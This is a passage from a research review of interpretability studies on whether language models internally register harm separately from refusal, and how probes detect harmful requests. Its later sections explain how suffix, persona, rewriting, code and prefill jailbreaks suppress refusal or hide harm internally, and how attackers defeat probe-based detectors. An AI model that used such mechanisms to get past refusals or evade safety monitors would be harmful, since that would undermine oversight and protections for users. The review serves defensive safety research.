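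*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) shows how this can happen in models that run the same layers several times. After one loop, a probe trained at that point separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with scores of 0.960, 0.967 and 0.982. The refusal direction from the end of the computation did less well on the same hidden states, with scores of 0.880, 0.887 and 0.966. The information was present early, but along a somewhat different direction. The highest cosine between the early and final refusal directions in any of the models was 0.842.

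Measuring harmfulness at the end of the request has another problem, because the last token there can be a full stop, a question mark or any word, while the last template token is the same in every prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token of the instruction explained how strongly prompts aligned with the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 runs, and therefore rejected this direction as a comparison for the refusal direction. The reply inversion task partly eases this concern, since a direction that reflected only punctuation should not change whether a model judges a request harmful.

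It's also unclear what counts as a low cosine. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) calculated that two unrelated directions in OLMo 3 7B would typically have a cosine of about 0.012. When he drew random directions that matched the spread of the model's hidden states, 95% of the cosines were below 0.070. If Llama 2 is similar, a cosine of 0.1 indicates a weak relationship between harmfulness and refusal rather than none.

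Near the start of the answer, chance cosines are much higher. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that hidden states there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, far fewer than at the tokens of the request. In so small a space, unrelated directions often point partly the same way. He compared a refusal direction with a moral judgment direction, which he computed from the hidden states that came before approving and disapproving verdicts. Both came from the same token, which avoids the problem of comparing different positions:

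| Model | Cosine between refusal and moral judgment | Level that 95% of chance cosines stay below |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |

He considers the separation clear in OLMo and Llama but marginal in Qwen. When he removed the refusal direction from OLMo, its refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its score on moral judgments barely changed (0.73 and 0.75). This is good evidence that a model can stop refusing and still judge whether an action is wrong. However, that is a broader task than recognizing that a request is harmful.

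*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. At every layer, the change in hidden states that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction (the largest cosine was 0.095). The change was much larger in late layers, growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The model detected harm in its middle layers, in a form shared across languages, even though it refused more reliably in some languages than in others.

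Two directions can also have a low cosine because one of them hardly measures anything. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* describes a search for a direction that separates refusing from complying in the first tokens of answers after a prefill attack. One such direction had a cosine of 0.06 with the harmfulness direction, but it separated refusing from complying poorly (AUC 0.648), and adding it restored refusal in at most 7% of harmful cases. Adding the harmfulness direction restored refusals, though not selectively, and adding a random direction of the same length restored none.

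The study concludes that refusal isn't a separable linear feature. This seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues, but they computed their refusal direction at the template tokens, before the answer. A model may have a clear refusal direction at those tokens but no equivalent one in an answer that an attacker has already started.

### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. They used gradient descent to search for directions instead of subtracting averages. The search favored directions that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, and it penalized changes to the model's ordinary answers.

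They then extended the search to whole sets of directions. A refusal cone contains every direction that one can make by adding perpendicular basis directions with non-negative weights:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring how often removing each one led the model to answer harmful requests. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

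They also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new hidden states from what remains. When they removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the one found by subtracting averages, the second direction also became weaker in later layers, and the same happened in reverse. So even a cosine of zero between the harmfulness and refusal directions wouldn't show that the two are independent.

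Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the hidden states at any layer. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original refusal direction.

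One of these directions could represent harmfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues selected them all for their effect on refusal, which would also weaken if the model no longer marked a request as harmful. Their work shows that refusal has more than one internal control but doesn't identify what each control represents. Running the reply inversion task with each direction would help distinguish those that change the model's judgment of harmfulness from those that affect only refusal.

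*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to harm, such as when the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differ, and those for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the others. But steering with any of them has much the same effect, increasing both refusal and over-refusal.

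If models use a shared mechanism to refuse harmful requests and requests they lack the ability to fulfill, that mechanism is probably not a signal of harm. An analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this. It found a common core for refusal, along with features specific to each kind. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning.

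### Does the harm signal cause the refusal?

Harmfulness and refusal can be separate signals even if one normally triggers the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for such a link in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the ten features at each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they then kept the 20 of these features with the largest estimated effect on whether the model begins with a refusal. They labeled the features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

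Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features weakened them by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as many refusals do, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. But when Yeo and colleagues held the refusal features at their original values, suppressing the harm features in Llama did little to stop refusals. The harm features therefore seem to cause refusal mainly by activating the refusal features.

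This matches the order of events that Zhao and colleagues found, since the harm features often respond to particular words in the request, while the refusal features are strongest at the template tokens. But the two groups define harm differently. A feature that marked harm in general would appear in all seven categories, so Yeo and colleagues would have labeled it a refusal feature. They also started from features close to the refusal direction, which would probably exclude any feature similar to Llama 2's harmfulness direction, because that direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

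Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of harmful request than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. The researchers then subtracted harmfulness directions from the model's representations of requests in this category and asked it whether the requests were harmful. Subtracting the category's own direction changed the answer to "No" in every case, as did subtracting the one for adult content. The direction for political campaigning did so in 32% of cases, and a direction averaged over all categories did so in 52%. A single harmfulness direction is therefore a simplification, as is a single refusal direction.

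Reblitz-Richardson also found a link from harm to refusal, but a narrow one. He took 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo and replaced part of one request's hidden state with the corresponding part of the other's, using a small set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. As he replaced more directions, the model's moral judgments changed more, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about what a single harm direction produced. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside these moral directions. OLMo's refusals seem to depend on only a small part of the information it uses for moral judgment. The result may not generalize, because refusal in Llama depended on broader moral content and the results for Qwen were inconclusive.

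These moral directions also seem to have formed before the refusal direction. They appeared during OLMo's pretraining, and the cosine between their versions before and after later training was 0.757. Reblitz-Richardson computed the refusal direction from a contrast between requests, and the same contrast in the pretrained model gave a direction whose cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.155. He interprets this as evidence that later training built the control for refusal mostly from scratch, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn to recognize harm mainly in pretraining.

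*Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that a strong harm signal may not cause refusal at all. Amplifying its "recognition axis" made models interpret ambiguous prompts as harmful, but even very strong amplification didn't increase refusals. This conflicts with the 94% refusal rate that Zhao and colleagues obtained by adding the harmfulness direction in Llama 3. One possible reason is that they computed this direction from requests that the model refused, so it may include some of the refusal signal. But the refusal signal can't be the dominant part, since adding the direction in the reply inversion task produced "Certainly" instead of "No".

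The link may also be stronger in some models than in others, as the weaker effects in Llama 2 and Qwen2 suggest. It may vary between layers of the same model too. *HARC* finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in late layers.

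## Whether the internal signal tracks harm or alarming words

Most evidence for an internal harm signal comes from comparing a model's hidden states on two collections of prompts, often harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The collections also differ in vocabulary, phrasing and source, and a probe could use any of these differences to separate them. If the probe relies on alarming words, a high score on a jailbroken prompt shows only that the prompt still contains those words, not that the model still represents the harm.

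Steering experiments only partly settle whether the signal tracks harm or alarming words. Steering models along the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues identified made them call harmless requests harmful, but using a direction that represents dangerous topics might do the same.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the objection on seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Their probes read the last layer at the last token and were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections they were trained on. Probes trained on Alpaca and one harmful collection, then tested on other harmful collections, flagged only 0.4% to 43% of the requests in AdvBench and 0% to 31% of those in HarmBench.

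A badly placed cutoff could explain only part of this. After training on a collection called ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B flagged 1.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests and 4.8% of Dolly's harmless prompts, so at that cutoff it did worse than guessing. The probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, since Alpaca and AdvBench both consist mostly of instructions.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, false alarms on the AdvBench rewrites fell from 76% to 17% for Gemma 3 4B and from 79% to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Familiar phrasing was evidently enough to trigger the probes.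 However, these probes also tended to classify unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so the drop in false alarms overstates how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate when trained and tested on the same collections. So near-perfect accuracy on such data is no evidence that a probe has found anything in the hidden states beyond the wording. Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't solve the problem.

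The probes' mistakes don't show that the models fail to recognize harm. Harm and alarming phrasing always occurred together in the probes' training data, so nothing in training favored detecting one over the other. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly, they correctly classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests and 99.8% of the harmless prompts. But the researchers report these verdicts only for the original collections, not for the harmless rewrites, so the models might have made some of the same mistakes as the probes.

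David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, obtained much better results with more varied training data. They used 13 benchmarks and always tested on one they had left out of training. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained without HarmBench had an AUC of 0.81 on it. When they appended an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction, the AUC rose to 0.91.

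The average gain was smaller, at 3.8 percentage points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5 9B. Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, helped about as much, so alarming words in the instruction can't explain the gain. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness, and their test doesn't show that it does. They compared each harmful benchmark with one shared pool of harmless prompts, so vocabulary common to many harmful benchmarks could also produce good scores. As with self-judgment, the improved score may also reflect something the model computes only when asked.

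### Varying harm and wording separately

Kwon, an independent researcher, tested the probe used in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* on XSTest, whose safe questions contain alarming words. The probe reads Qwen2.5 1.5B's activations at the last token before the answer, and Kwon trained it on AdvBench and Alpaca. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful prompts phrased like its training data, 0.49 for XSTest's unsafe questions and 0.21 for the safe ones. Only 12% of the safe questions scored above the cutoff of 0.5.

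The probe separated the unsafe from the safe XSTest questions with an AUC of 0.79. This is the study's best evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary and source, because the same team wrote both sets of questions to share vocabulary. Still, the safe question scored higher in about a fifth of safe-unsafe pairs. The fall from 0.97 to 0.49 suggests that much of a typical score came from resemblance to AdvBench.

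Kwon tried to fix this by adding harmful prompts from a second collection to the training data. The new probe caught more of the unsafe questions, but it also wrongly flagged 64% of the safe ones, up from 12%. More varied harmful examples may just train a probe to flag more alarming words, unless the harmless examples contain those words too.

Wang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest's safe questions, while Kwon found a rate of 12%. A low rate can be misleading. If XSTest's style lowers a probe's scores on all its questions, the probe can avoid false alarms without being good at telling safe questions from unsafe ones.

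Kwon also designed a two-by-two test that varies harm and alarming wording independently. It uses four groups of 120 existing prompts, sorted with a list of alarming words that Kwon finalized before looking at the results.

| Prompts | Source | Refusal rate | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
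| Harmless, with alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

Among harmful prompts, alarming words changed neither the refusal rate nor the probe score. In a regression of refusal on both factors, harm had a coefficient of 5.12 and alarming wording 2.20. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, and that wording has a smaller effect, which appears as over-refusal. Since Qwen refused every harmful prompt, a small effect of wording on those prompts could have gone unnoticed. Kwon therefore repeated the test with SmolLM2, a model that refuses less. SmolLM2 refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of those without them, and 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words.

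However, the design has a serious flaw because all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and none of the harmless ones do. AdvBench also supplied the probe's harmful training examples, so a probe that had learned only AdvBench's style would give both harmful groups a score near 0.98. The test shows that the listed words aren't the probe's main cue, but the prompts' phrasing or source still could be.

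The same problem affects the study's claim that the harm signal is intact in a prefill attack. The attack's words come after the request, so they can't change the hidden states at the request. Kwon adds that harmful prompts the model answered scored as high as those it refused (0.975 and 0.966), and argues that the probe's preference for AdvBench phrasing cancels out because both groups come from that collection. But a probe that detected only AdvBench's phrasing would also score both groups equally high.

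A weaker prefill gives somewhat better evidence. With it, the model still refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts, and the probe's score predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The number of alarming words and the length of the prompt predicted refusal no better than chance. So the score contains some information relevant to refusal that word counts don't, although Kwon acknowledges that differences in topic or severity could explain this result.

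### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A stricter test compares harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) had language models write pairs of similarly framed requests, one seeking harmful help and one seeking help with legitimate work, and reviewed each pair by hand. For each of five open models, he computed a harmfulness direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Other developers had modified two of these models to refuse less.

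These directions separated new AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe questions almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the AUCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the cutoff chosen on the original data, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

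Yet the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. A probe could produce both results if it responds to harm, but more strongly to topic. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and a harmless one scores 8, while a harmful request about taxes scores 5 and a harmless one scores 4. Each harmful request outscores its partner, but the harmless malware request outscores the harmful tax request, so the AUC is 0.75. Any cutoff that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless one about malware.

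Schwarz may have made this worse by taking the largest value of each component of the hidden state across all tokens in the request, which could let a single alarming word dominate the score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which most of the probes tested flagged conversations about how to win a game that simulates an epidemic. A probe that took more of the context into account classified them correctly.

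When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs instead, they could distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic in all three models he tested. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to make this distinction, but probes trained on the usual comparison of AdvBench with Alpaca had mostly detected something broader. Text-only classifiers trained on the original data also did worse on the matched pairs, which again points to the data as the cause.

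Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used the same approach on a much larger scale. They point out that in many public safety datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone. For their own data, they had Claude rewrite each harmful request together with a harmless twin that shared as many words as possible. For instance, a request about printing banknotes was paired with one about printing stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, and had later pairs use those words in the other kind.

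For their jailbreak test, they placed both requests in each pair inside the same attack, using 257 public templates and four encodings. Both examples ended with the same refusal, so neither it nor the attack could reveal which request was harmful. They trained probes on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labeled examples.

With enough examples, a probe's error (1 minus its AUC) fell as a power law in the number of parameters, $N$:

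$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

This form fitted all six tasks in the Qwen2.5 family, including plain harmful requests and requests inside jailbreaks, though with different constants for each task. In a task about true and false statements, doubling a model's size reduced the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer examples to approach their lowest error.

These are some of the best-controlled results on whether hidden states distinguish harmful from harmless requests inside an attack. They suggest that, even when the wording is closely matched, hidden states contain this information and it is easier to read in larger models. Because the models had not been through safety training, the results also fit the earlier evidence that models learn to recognize harm mainly in pretraining. But a probe trained on up to a million examples may find a distinction that the model never uses. The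 tests also don't cover chat models that have complied with an attack.

### Comparisons with detectors that read text

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four probes with two text monitors, which are language models trained to classify a conversation from its words. All six scored the same responses from Qwen2.5 32B. The probes had AUCs of 0.965 to 0.982, and the text monitors had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996. The probes were also less reliable at a fixed cutoff. When the researchers set the cutoff to allow 1% false alarms, the probe with the best AUC caught 90% of the harmful responses with 3.9% false alarms, while a text monitor fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 7B caught 93% with 0.2%.

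Probes need much less computation than text monitors because they reuse hidden states that the model has already computed, so they can be worth using even if they are less accurate. When the question is whether the model recognizes harm, a text monitor's success doesn't imply that a probe is reading superficial features, because a model would recognize harm by understanding the text. A more useful baseline is a classifier too simple to understand anything, such as naive Bayes. If it matches the probe, the test results can't show whether the probe is detecting recognition or just counting words.

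### Probes in production models

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested probes on much larger models than most academic studies use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their tests include harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a past breach happened. Experts selected and labeled these questions. The results below are for two of the probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the same inputs.

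| Type of error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary harmless prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses plain attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses requests inside known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

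The selected probe flags most harmful security requests and few harmless ones, so it can't be relying only on the topic. Kramár and colleagues trained it on data that included similar harmless questions, which the usual comparison between AdvBench and Alpaca lacks. They didn't train it on the known jailbreaks, yet it missed only 2.4% of them.

The simple probe missed 70.5% of the same jailbreaks. It averages its score over every token, so a long attack can dilute the signal from a short harmful request. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. A researcher who used only the simple probe might conclude that these attacks keep the model from recognizing harm, when the main problem was how the probe combined its scores.

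The stories are a harder case because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them to conceal the attack, and an automatic check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful. The error rates imply that, for at least 22% of the attacks, the selected probe missed the attack but Gemini 2.5 Flash caught it when prompted to classify it. In these cases, either the probe failed to detect a signal that was present, or the model recognized the harm only when asked.

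In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe read all layers while the model wrote its answer. With the probe as a safeguard, about 1.4% of these attacks succeeded, nearly as low a rate as with a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The errors of the probe and that classifier were also more independent of each other than the errors of two text classifiers, so the hidden states seem to offer some information that a text classifier doesn't fully use.

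However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which suggests it still responds partly to the topic. It also ran on the answer as the model wrote it, so a high score may reflect harmful content in the answer instead of recognition that the request was harmful.

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or fewer than 1 in 100 of those the probe passed on. Anthropic could set a low cutoff for the probe because the second classifier filtered out false alarms, so these figures don't measure the probe's best accuracy. They do show that a score can be useful for screening even when it comes nowhere near establishing that a request is harmful.

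Guan and colleagues note that attackers have also defeated detectors of this kind by optimizing their inputs against them. The signal that a particular probe reads can therefore disappear while the model still produces the harmful answer.

### What a study needs to control for

A probe score is evidence of harm recognition only if the probe is trained and tested on harmful and harmless prompts that match in source, topic and phrasing. Researchers should also test the probe on prompts from a source it wasn't trained on, and run a word-counting classifier on the same data. Only the probe's improvement over that classifier is evidence that it detects more than wording.

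A test on jailbreaks has to put harmless requests inside the same attack as the harmful ones. Otherwise the score may respond to the attack rather than to the harm, as the judges did when Brown and colleagues attached adversarial suffixes to harmless requests. A study should report error rates at a cutoff chosen beforehand as well as the AUC.

Alarming wording can also distort comparisons between harm and refusal. On XSTest, Kwon found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and first took this to mean that refusal depends on a separate feature. Kwon later withdrew this interpretation because the model had refused many harmless questions for their alarming words, so the refusal direction partly encoded wording. Zhao and colleagues also relied on refused XSTest questions when they found that harm and refusal were separate. Their finding would be more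 convincing if it held for refused harmless requests that contain no alarming words.

To show that a model recognizes a harmful request unprompted, a probe has to read the model's hidden states before the model writes any harmful content and before anyone asks it to judge the request. A low probe score may not mean that an attack hid the harm, since the same jailbreaks escaped one Gemini probe most of the time and another hardly ever. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should try several ways of reading the hidden states, including a probe trained on matched requests inside that kind of attack.

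## Which jailbreaks hide the harm and which only stop the refusal

An attack that hides the harm should lower the model's harm signal, while one that only stops the refusal should lower only the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues measured both signals for three kinds of attack, and in *HARC*, Chua and colleagues measured them for three more.

Six attacks are a small sample. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, sorts single-message attacks alone into 17 mechanisms.

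### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues tested optimized suffixes, persuasion, and templates that put the request inside a persona or scenario. They used the same similarity score as in their earlier comparison of hidden states, averaged over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^{l}\big(h^{l}_{\text{end of request}}\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^{l}\big(h^{l}_{\text{last template token}}\big)$$

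A positive harm score means the prompt is closer to harmful requests than to harmless ones. A positive refusal score means it is closer to requests the model refuses than to those it accepts.

Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harm score sometimes stayed high. With persuasion, the harm score was sometimes negative, meaning that, by this measure, the model represented the request as harmless.

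Zhao and colleagues then built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags any prompt with a positive harm score. They compared it with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The table shows how many successful jailbreak prompts each flagged.

| Model under attack | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76% |
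| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75% | 53.5% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% |

The suffix results are consistent across the three models, and persuasion lowered the harm score below zero in 25% to 58% of cases. The template result for Qwen2 is an exception. Nearly half of the templates that worked on Qwen2 registered as harmless, although Llama Guard classified 91.4% of the prompts as harmful from their text.

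This result may reflect the detector more than the templates. Latent Guard flagged only 54.6% of the harmful requests from another collection that Qwen2 accepted without any attack. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that zero may not be the right cutoff. Models are hard to compare because each was tested only on the prompts that worked on it. Llama Guard's detection rate for templates varies from 50% to 91.4% across these tests, even though the classifier is the same.

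The rates for persuasion may also be low because some of the prompts were no longer very harmful. Persuasion rewords the request, and the new wording may ask for something milder, such as a general discussion of how to prevent a crime. Because Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, the successes may include harmless answers to milder requests. A low harm score would be correct for those requests.

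The high rates may also be misleading, because the researchers didn't test harmless requests with suffixes or inside templates. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, the Llama 2 version of Latent Guard flagged 73% of the unsafe messages and 65% of the safe ones. Its perfect scores on suffixes and templates may therefore largely reflect a tendency to flag unusual input. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions flagged only 17% and 20% of the safe messages, so their high rates on suffixes are better evidence that the harm signal remains. Even so, a suffix could trigger the detector in a way that ordinary messages don't.

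### How a suffix stops the refusal

A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the request's hidden states, and any information about harm encoded there remains available. The suffix can only affect the processing of its own tokens, the template tokens and the answer.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif looked for where the suffix takes effect. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They then sampled 1,000 of the successful jailbreaks and blocked attention to the suffix from different later parts of the text.

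When the template tokens couldn't attend to the suffix, the attack almost always failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text, such as the agreement at the start of the answer, only occasionally stopped the attack. Blocking it from the template tokens also stopped most attacks when the researchers supplied the agreement themselves, as in a prefill attack. So these suffixes do more than get the model to start its answer by agreeing.

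They also tried the reverse. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each pair containing one successful and one failed attack on the same request, and copied the attention layers' output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token, they split the attention output $Y$ there into the parts that come from different tokens. The contribution of a group of tokens $T$ is

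$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes $(1.8, 0.5)$ and the request contributes $(0.2, -0.5)$, the total is $(2, 0)$. The suffix then scores 0.9 and the request 0.1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues use the term "hijacking" for the strong influence of optimized suffixes in a model's upper layers. In one example they plot, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Across 30 harmful requests, optimized suffixes had over 1.5 times as much influence in the upper layers as other added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions.

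Hijacking would explain how a model can register harm at the end of a request and show little sign of refusing a few tokens later. The suffix leaves the harm signal at the end of the request intact, but little of the request's content reaches the tokens where the model normally forms a refusal. But the score measures the request's total influence and doesn't isolate information about harm.

Suffixes that hijacked the template tokens more strongly tended to work on more requests, but the correlation was moderate (0.55 at the best layer). The same trend appeared among attacks that the model refused, so a suffix can hijack these tokens strongly and still fail to jailbreak the model.

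Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the effect without retraining the models. They found the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their size. The success rate on a set of suffix attacks fell from about 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the models evidently still had most of what they needed to resist these attacks. MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point.

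### Toxic and jailbreak concepts

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *JBShield* that models recognize a "toxic concept" in both plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, but that jailbreaks also activate a "jailbreak concept" that overrides the toxic one.

To find the toxic concept, they paired harmful prompts with benign ones at random and took the difference between each pair's hidden states at the last token. They then used singular value decomposition to find the main direction these differences share. They repeated this with jailbreak and benign prompts to get a second version of the toxic concept, which they compared with the first. To find the jailbreak concept, they paired jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones.

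They interpreted each direction by finding the words most strongly associated with it. These often included words like "toxic" and "danger" for the toxic concept, and "sure" and "yes" for the jailbreak concept. The latter suggests that the jailbreak concept pushes the model toward agreeing, which may be the same change that other researchers measure as a loss of refusal.

Their detector flags a prompt as a jailbreak when the prompt activates both the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept. Across five open models and nine attacks, it had an average F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect). When they strengthened the toxic concept and weakened the jailbreak concept in flagged prompts, average attack success fell from 61% to 2%. Because they changed both, the result doesn't show whether the toxic signal had been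 too weak or the jailbreak signal too strong.

The evidence that models recognize harm here is also weaker than it looks. A long jailbreak prompt differs from a random benign prompt in many ways besides harm, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideal pairs would differ in only one concept. Finding a similar toxic direction in jailbreak prompts doesn't show that the signal is as strong as in plain requests. This may be why Zhao and colleagues got a different result, finding that accepted harmful requests move toward the harmless side at the last token. A prompt could be closer to harmless requests overall and still carry some of the harm signal.

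*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) explains that JBShield computes a separate jailbreak direction for each family of attacks, so the jailbreak concept isn't a single signal common to all of them. Because the detector requires both the harm signal and the jailbreak signal, an attack that removes either one should escape it.

Detecting a jailbreak is also different from detecting harm. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers to tell jailbreak prompts from benign ones using the hidden states of eight models. Three were base models that had never learned to refuse, and one was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety mechanisms removed. They found similar patterns across the models. A jailbreak may stand out because of its instructions, format or length, so we can't infer from this result whether the models registered the harmful request. Kadali and Papalexakis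 also caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt are easy to separate doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

### Personas, rewriting and code

In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues measured three other attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: DAN, a well-known persona that supposedly has no restrictions; PAIR, which rewrites the request; and CodeAttack, which turns the request into a programming task.

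They computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues, from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1, successful jailbreaks gave these results:

| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona (DAN) | High | Low |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | Negative | High |
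| Code (CodeAttack) | Low | Low |
| Ordinary harmless request | Low | Low |

The persona attack only stopped the model from refusing. Inside the model, the code attack looked almost the same as a harmless request, as one would expect of an attack that hides the harm.

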